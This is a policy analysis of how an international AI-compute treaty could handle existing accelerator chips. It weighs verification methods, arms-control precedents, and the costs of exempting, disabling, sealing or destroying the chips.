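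Chips are also easier to track than buildings, because only a few factories make advanced accelerators and each chip can carry a serial number from the day it leaves. An operator can empty a suspicious building before inspectors arrive. Tracking works less well for older chips, which have changed hands for years without anyone following them. Some will have no trail by the time a treaty begins, and to find those, inspectors will still have to look for the buildings that house them.

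Electricity data helps most at small declared sites. If an operator declares 4,000 H100s, the site should draw no more than about 5.6 megawatts, and a reading of 10 megawatts would be a reason to visit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, another 5,000 would raise the total by only 5%, which could also result from hot weather or heavier use. Undeclared chips at a large declared data centre are therefore hard to detect from power readings, but an inspector could find them by counting the racks.

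National power data is of little use for finding undeclared chips. China consumes about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts. The example violation would use 200 megawatts, less than 0.02% of that.

Inspectors therefore need leads. Under the draft, parties agree not to interfere with each other's satellites and other intelligence gathering. Governments are also expected to search at home, for example by going through distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who build data centres. These searches work when a government wants to find its companies' hidden chips, but according to the commentary, they may not be enough if the government itself is hiding them.

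Insiders can reveal hidden chips that satellites can't see. The draft treaty would protect anyone who reports them, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. In the US, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and still needed the House's approval after the Senate vote. A reward based on fines suits cases against smuggling companies, but a government won't fine itself for a secret cluster, so an engineer who worked there would need the asylum more than the money.

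Once it has a lead, the agency could order a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site. If a majority of its 15-member Executive Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year unless the Council raises the limit.

Twenty visits would achieve little without good information. If 29 hidden sites were scattered among 1,000 buildings with enough power, 20 random visits would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one. Among 10,000 buildings, the chance would be 6%. The draft also requires the inspected party to approve the team's inspectors, so the treaty should settle the list of inspectors before any party has something to hide.

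### What a 2% error would hide

Suppose the parties declare 10 million H100-equivalents and outside records suggest that 2% are missing. The gap is equivalent to 200,000 H100s, which is more than enough for the example violation, even though 2% would be a good result in most kinds of stocktaking. The current stock is much larger than 10 million, so the same percentage would be a larger gap.

| Stock in H100-equivalents | 2% of it | Example violations | Error equal to one violation |
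|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200,000 | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| 20 million (sold by the end of 2025) | 400,000 | 2.8 | 0.7% |
| 40 million (extrapolated for autumn 2026) | 800,000 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 14 million (five large American companies) | 280,000 | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| 1.8 million (China, smuggled chips included) | 36,000 | 0.25 | 8% |

The last row is reassuring only if legacy chips do the whole training run. If restricted chips generated the training text, the violator might need as few as 29,000 legacy H100s, and a 2% gap in China's list would be large enough to hide them. About 290 H100s would be enough to break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. No count of millions of chips could be that precise, so the draft also relies on its ban on certain AI research and on its other checks.

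A 2% gap can arise without cheating, because owners scrap chips without telling the maker and dealers go out of business. Clerical errors can also contribute, especially when they affect whole batches. If clerks got 1% of 10 million individual entries wrong, each by one chip and equally often in both directions, the mistakes would mostly cancel and leave a net error of around 300 chips. If the chips were instead recorded in shipments of 1,000, and clerks left out or double-counted 1% of the shipments, again equally often, the net error would be around 10,000 chips.

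A gap of 200,000 is too large for either kind of random mistake to explain. It would have to have a systematic cause, such as a category of chips that nobody counted, years of unrecorded scrapping, or concealment. Inspectors could test the innocent explanations one by one. For example, scrapped chips should mostly be older models, so a gap made up largely of B200s would need a different explanation.

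The International Atomic Energy Agency designs its nuclear inspections around a fixed quantity rather than a percentage. For plutonium the quantity is 8 kilograms, which the agency treats as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. This is a precedent for giving every party the same allowance in H100-equivalents.

### How earlier declarations held up

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest precedent. Each state had to declare the quantities and exact locations of its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it. Omissions from the declarations took much longer to discover.

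Some of them may have been honest. Albania declared about 16 tonnes in 2003, nine years after ratifying the Convention, when it found a bunker of mustard gas that its communist government had acquired decades earlier. It would be even easier for a government to lose track of servers that a bankrupt company left in a warehouse.

Other omissions were deliberate. Libya declared its stock in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 the new government reported several hundred more filled munitions. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at fewer than 30 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, spent the next decade asking about gaps, and Syria amended its declaration many times. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the organisation said it had information about more than 100 other sites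 that might have been involved.

The Convention also allows challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop them. The MIRI draft sets a higher bar, requiring a majority in favour. Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, even over Syria. Governments seem to have feared the political damage from making an accusation, or from an inspection that found nothing. Routine random visits to undeclared sites would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to make an accusation.

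The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its parties exchanged detailed lists by unit and location and updated them every year. In the first 120 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors could visit a fifth of the declared units and sites. The lists for the treaty area proved fairly accurate, and the worst disputes concerned weapons that the Soviet Union had excluded from the count.

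Before signing the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. It also claimed that the weapons of three army divisions were exempt because it had transferred them to the navy. The other parties refused to ratify the treaty until the Soviet Union settled both matters. In June 1991 it promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals and to make up for the naval ones with cuts elsewhere.

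A government facing a limit on accelerators could keep some out of the count by shipping them to a country outside the treaty or assigning them to a military laboratory. The reference date should therefore fall before serious negotiations begin, so that each party has to account for chips it has moved since. Each party's list should also cover chips that its companies own abroad. Sellers' records would help, because a chip keeps the same serial number and date of sale wherever it goes.

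Russia stopped exchanging data under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Its old lists became less useful as its factories built new tanks. A list of legacy chips would stay useful for longer after a similar breakdown, provided that the country hadn't started making unrestricted chips again. Other governments would still know the maximum capability of its declared chips, but not how many chips it had never declared.

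## Retiring, disabling or exempting old chips

Once a country has declared its legacy chips, the treaty must still specify what happens to them. New firmware or slower networks could restrict some. These methods won't work for others, because the hardware can't enforce the restriction, the manufacturer won't help, or the other parties don't trust the result. MIRI's draft would keep such chips at declared, monitored sites and let their owners use them for permitted work.

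Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that, under any treaty of this kind, computing power must be under a control regime wherever someone holds enough of it to violate the treaty. When inspectors find chips outside the regime, they must monitor or dismantle them. An exemption alone does neither, so it is safe only for small quantities or for chips that inspectors keep monitoring.

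### Six choices

| Choice | What inspectors could confirm | Can the owner reverse it? | Who pays | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt for good | Listed chips are still at their sites | Nothing to reverse | No one directly, but other parties carry the risk | Missing chips, or separate groups cabled together |
| Exempt until a fixed date | The same, and later that none remain in use | The parties could extend the date | Owners, when the date arrives | A jump in reported breakages or sales near the date |
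| Exchange for restricted chips | An old chip came in for each new one | No, once inspectors destroy the old chip | Whoever funds the new chips | Dead or relabelled chips among those handed in |
| Disable the fast links | Physical damage, and a speed test on a sample | Perhaps, with repair work on every board | Owners, through lost capacity | Repaired boards, or speeds above the limit |
| Store under seal, powered off | Intact seals and no power use | Yes, within days | Owners, through lost income | Broken seals, or empty casings |
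| Destroy | Serial number, a working test, and the remains | No | Owners, or taxpayers who compensate them | Fake boards, or salvaged memory on the market |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a scheme that would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. An accelerator anywhere else would count as a violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to work out how it had been used.

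Article V of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* bans destroying chips without the agency present and selling salvaged parts without the agency's permission.

### Exempting the stock: the fissile-material dispute

Diplomats have argued about a similar exemption for nuclear material since the 1990s. In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Two years later the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, agreed to negotiate a ban but left open whether it would cover material that countries already held. The main nuclear powers, which had large stocks, wanted the ban to cover only new production. Pakistan, which had less material than India, objected that this would make its disadvantage permanent. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, and there is still no treaty.

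China could make Pakistan's argument about accelerators. The five large American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, and China owns about 1.8 million, including smuggled chips. Exempting all of them would lock in a ratio of nearly eight to one in the only chips that can still form a large cluster. Cutting both stocks by the same percentage would not change the ratio. Letting each side keep 1 million would require the American companies to give up 13 million and China 800,000, which Washington would resist as hard as China would resist an exemption.

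Accelerators eventually fail, so an exempt stock shrinks, though perhaps over decades. Plutonium lasts far longer, with a half-life of about 24,000 years. The shrinking stock might make a permanent exemption easier for the weaker side to accept, but only if nobody can add chips to it.

### Stockpiling, resale and export

Buyers hurry to order chips when they know a cut-off date is coming. In August 2023, Chinese internet companies expecting the United States to tighten its export rules, as it did that October, reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including some 100,000 A800s at around $10,000 each. If they had spent the whole sum on A800s, they would have bought the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s, slightly more than the example violation.

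A treaty would set off the same rush to buy in many countries at once. Factories can't suddenly make many more chips, so the rush would mostly affect who gets them. It could also affect which models the factories build, because a maker with a link-restricted design ready would have a reason to delay it while the old one sold well. Exempting only chips made before the negotiations began would remove most of the incentive to rush.

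A deadline for giving up chips creates a rush to use them first. An owner who must surrender a cluster at the end of 2029 has a strong incentive to run its largest training job that year. Countries also miss disarmament deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its parties until 2007 to destroy their stocks and allowed extensions to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

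Permanently exempting old chips would make them a scarce good. American law lets civilians own and trade machine guns registered before May 1986, but none made since. A military-pattern rifle that cost on the order of $1,000 at the time now sells for more than $20,000. Prices for exempt AI chips wouldn't keep rising like that for long, because newer chips do the same arithmetic at lower cost, but no legal new chip could replace an old one in a large cluster.

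Old chips with their links intact are already in demand. In September 2026 a Chinese company was looking for 16 H200 servers (128 chips) to pre-train a model with 300 billion parameters, according to SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. Scarcity has also pushed up prices where export rules limit supply. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, repeats a Financial Times report that black-market prices for restricted Nvidia chips in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

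A drafter can limit the windfall by tying the exemption to the owner and the site, so that it lapses when the chip is sold. The owner could still use the chip but could not charge a buyer extra for the exemption. Big cloud companies could accept this. Smaller ones that borrow against their chips would object, because a lender wants collateral it can sell.

Owners facing a deadline can also sell abroad. If a chip is worth $12,500 in a country outside the treaty and nothing at home, its owner will tend to sell it there, where it can join a cluster that inspectors have no right to visit. Under Article VI of MIRI's draft, the agency would therefore refuse by default any transfer of AI chips to a country outside the treaty. The 1922 naval treaty had a similar rule against passing warships to foreign navies, which was easier to enforce because battleships are harder to smuggle than chips.

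### Scrapping and exchange: the Washington Naval Treaty

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers and scrapped many that were already in service or half built. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the treaty conference by proposing to scrap 66 ships totaling nearly 1.9 million tons.

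The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 lists the ships to be scrapped by name in a table, according to a note in *If Anyone Builds It*. Navies had six months to make each ship unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping it by sinking it, breaking it up or converting it into a target. Later, a navy could build a replacement only for a ship at least 20 years old, and it had to scrap the old one. An equivalent treaty for chips would list old chips by serial number, set a deadline for scrapping each one and allow a restricted chip to be switched on only after the chip it replaces had been scrapped.

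During the Washington Naval Treaty negotiations, Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on the scrapping list. To balance this exemption, the Americans completed two more battleships and the British built two new ones. Similarly, a laboratory that asks to keep its newest cluster could lead rivals to demand exemptions of their own.

The treaty also let navies turn some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1922 carriers had looked like a minor class of ship. Negotiators who leave old chips free to run AI models might be underestimating them in the same way, since chips that only generate text can do a growing share of the work of training.

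The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because they could count one another's battleships. Even so, the treaty lasted only until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. Accelerators are too small and numerous to count that way, so a scheme for exchanging old chips would need inspectors at the handover.

A trade-in scheme attracts junk. When the US government paid owners to trade in old cars in 2009, it required each car to be driveable and to have been registered and insured for the previous year. Dealers then ruined the engine with a chemical solution. A chip exchange could do the same by accepting only chips listed in the baseline declaration, testing that they work and destroying them on the spot. Aarne and Petrie hope that governments could recall a fraction of existing chips after a census and fit them with the new controls, which would be cheaper than replacing them.

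### Disabling the links or sealing the chips

Permanently disabling the links seems like the natural compromise, since owners could still run models on the chips. The nearest nuclear precedent, which worked well, was Russia's dilution of 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel between 1993 and 2013. American power companies bought the fuel, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Reversing the dilution would have required an enrichment plant.

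An H100 is hard to disconnect from other servers while keeping it usable, because it sends data to them through the same PCIe connection that brings its instructions. Destroying its NVLink connections would make it harder for the chips in a server to share a large model, but they could still send data to other servers.

Slowing PCIe would help only a little, since even its lowest standard setting is too fast for a tight cap. The owner would also have to be unable to undo the change, as with a blown fuse, and only Nvidia could say whether the H100 has a spare fuse for this. Destroying the server's network sockets is easier, but the owner could move the chips to another server. So without the maker's help, disabling works only where inspectors can also keep track of the servers.

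Sealed storage is simpler to check, and MIRI's draft already relies on a verified switch-off as its fallback. But storage is easy to reverse. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran put thousands of centrifuges into storage that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored, then brought some back into use after the United States left the agreement.

Seals are therefore best for short periods, such as the months between the declaration and an exchange.

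### Destroying them: the chemical-weapons precedent

Inspectors were on site throughout the destruction of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each country paid to destroy its own weapons and for the inspectors who watched. In the mid-1980s, American officials expected destroying their stock to cost about $2 billion. It ended up costing around $40 billion, largely because burning or neutralising nerve agent near towns is dangerous and the public opposed it.

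Destroying AI chips would cost little compared with what their owners would lose. A shredder can destroy an accelerator in seconds, and ten sites that each handled 1,000 a day would get through 4 million in 400 days. Before destroying a chip, inspectors would match its serial number and switch it on. A Hopper or later chip could also sign a report with its own key, which would expose a fake. For an A100, inspectors could time a standard calculation.

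Governments owned the weapons in all of these precedents, and mustard gas had no civilian users to compensate. Most AI chips, however, belong to companies. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so if it ordered companies to destroy their chips, it would probably have to pay them close to market value. The Chinese state owns or can direct a larger share of its country's chip owners, and it would have far fewer chips to pay for.

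The Convention puts weapons made before 1925, and those made from 1925 to 1946 that have decayed too far to use, into a separate category with lighter rules. A chip treaty could similarly exempt very old models, but age alone is a poor test. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has rented out A100s, a 2020 design, under a contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Testing whether a chip still works would be closer to the Convention's rule for the later weapons.

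### What one generation would cost

Nvidia's Hopper generation is a convenient example because Jensen Huang disclosed its size (4 million H100s and H200s) and its price (about $25,000 each). The two models do arithmetic at the same speed, so together they count as 4 million H100-equivalents.

An owner buying the same chips again would pay more today. IFP, a Washington think tank, found sellers offering H200s to China at $27,000 and American online prices of around $30,000 to $34,000. Newer chips would replace the computing power for less, since 1.6 million B200s would match the whole generation. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, but prices have risen since then. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the data firm Silicon Data put a B200's resale value at 158% of its launch price after about a year.

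| Way of valuing the 4 million chips | Per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| What the first owners paid | $25,000 | $100 billion |
| New H200s at $30,000 | $30,000 | $120 billion |
| B200s with the same computing power, at $35,000 each | $14,000 | $56 billion |
| The same B200s at 158% of that price | $22,000 | $88 billion |
| Value left after three years, falling 30% a year | $8,600 | $34 billion |
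| Value left after three years of a six-year write-off | $12,500 | $50 billion |

The last two rows use the usual assumptions about how fast chips lose value. Silicon Data's figures suggest that the values in both are too low, because the H100 has lost less than half its price four years after release. That puts the generation's resale value above $50 billion. If the government paid that much, retiring enough H100s for one example violation would cost at least $1.8 billion.

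These figures cover only chips, and Epoch AI warns that servers, networks and buildings add substantial overheads. Those overheads matter for an exchange because Nvidia's 72-chip racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, while Tom's Hardware describes older halls designed for about 20 kilowatts a rack. An owner who exchanged H100 servers in an older hall for these racks would have to rebuild the hall.

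Sealing the chips would cost nearly as much as destroying them. 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*, another report of Silicon Data's figures, puts B200 rent at $5.73 an hour in mid-September 2026, or about $50,000 a year at full use. If H100s earned in proportion to their speed, the Hopper generation would bring in $80 billion a year before subtracting electricity, buildings and idle hours. Even if owners kept only a third of that, two years under seal would cost them more than $50 billion.

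Disabling the links would cause the smallest loss. If each eight-chip server kept its internal connections but could exchange only text with the outside, it could still do as many calculations per second, and its 640 gigabytes of memory would still hold Llama 3.1 405B. A law-abiding owner would be limited to 8 connected chips instead of the 128-chip pod that the treaty would have allowed. Training would be restricted far more, since one server could perform about 2.8 × 10²² operations in 100 days, about 1/18,000 of the Grok 4 run.

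It is uncertain how much output owners would lose when running models. A trillion-parameter model would fit in the server only if the operator stored each parameter in about half a byte. DeepSeek has described serving its large sparse model from groups of up to 144 chips, which is more efficient than using small groups. If smaller groups reduced output by a quarter, the generation would lose the equivalent of 1 million H100s, worth around $12.5 billion at the six-year write-off value. The quarter is a guess, and the loss would be close to zero for models that fit comfortably and total for models that don't fit.

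The A100 generation would be much cheaper to buy out. At the end of 2024, it still had roughly 2.5 million chips, with the computing power of about 800,000 H100s. Silicon Data values an A100 at 25% of its original price. If the original price was around $10,000, buying every A100 would cost about $6 billion and remove the equivalent of five example violations. A100 firmware is also the hardest to trust, so a buy-out fund should probably start with these chips. Owners with contracts like CoreWeave's would want more than the resale price.

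### Whether to leave old chips alone

A negotiator could reasonably decide to exempt old chips, since they become obsolete on their own and a fight over compensation could sink the agreement. Disposal complicated an earlier agreement, in which the United States and Russia each committed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The American plan depended on a plant in South Carolina, which the government cancelled in 2018 after its estimated cost passed $17 billion. Russia had already suspended the agreement in 2016, mainly over wider disputes with the United States, though Vladimir Putin had also complained about the American switch to a cheaper disposal method.

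The claim that chips lose value quickly has weakened since late 2025. Until then, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the industry expected rents for H100s and H200s to fall steeply as Blackwells arrived. Rents rose instead. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* summarises data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100s cost 35% more to rent by October 2026 than in January, and even A100s cost more. The size of the rise is doubtful, since the same data show B200 rents up 120% this year, while Silicon Data has them up about 30% by mid-September.

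Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that Huang, who sells the chips, now puts a chip's useful life at eight years or more. Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed Google architect who in 2024 put it at one to three years. The present shortage may end, and many old chips would then leave service faster, but a treaty that limits production would prolong the shortage.

Even if old chips are retired quickly, those that remain may be enough for a violation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the example violation, which needs 145,000 H100s at the start, would need about 5,400 after three years. If a fifth of the remaining chips were to fail each year, 40 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 20.5 million over the same period. That stock would be enough for about 4,000 violations,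 up from about 275 at the start. Leaving old chips to age works only if they retire faster than algorithms improve, and at these rates they don't come close. MIRI's draft would ban the research behind that progress in order to slow it.

Destroying the declared chips wouldn't remove the undeclared ones either. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% would be 600,000, enough for four example violations. A counting error matters more if only some of the declared chips are destroyed. If the American companies declared 95% of their 14 million and destroyed nine-tenths of what they declared, they would keep about 2 million, while the other side would expect them to have 1.3 million.

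Destroying existing chips would slow down a country that openly left the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country without existing chips and chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips were still in its data centres, it could start training soon after expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that risk to keep the treaty politically possible, and rely on inspections and the threat of a response.

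Aarne and Petrie give a reason to worry less about old chips. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the strongest models stay ahead of anything a small hidden cluster can train, and their owners can use them to build defences. On this view, a treaty needs to control only the frontier as it advances, and old chips matter little once they fall to a few percent of the total. The argument fails if the treaty freezes the frontier. Permitted models would then stop improving while a violator with old chips and better algorithms caught up, so the parties would have to deal with nearly every old chip.
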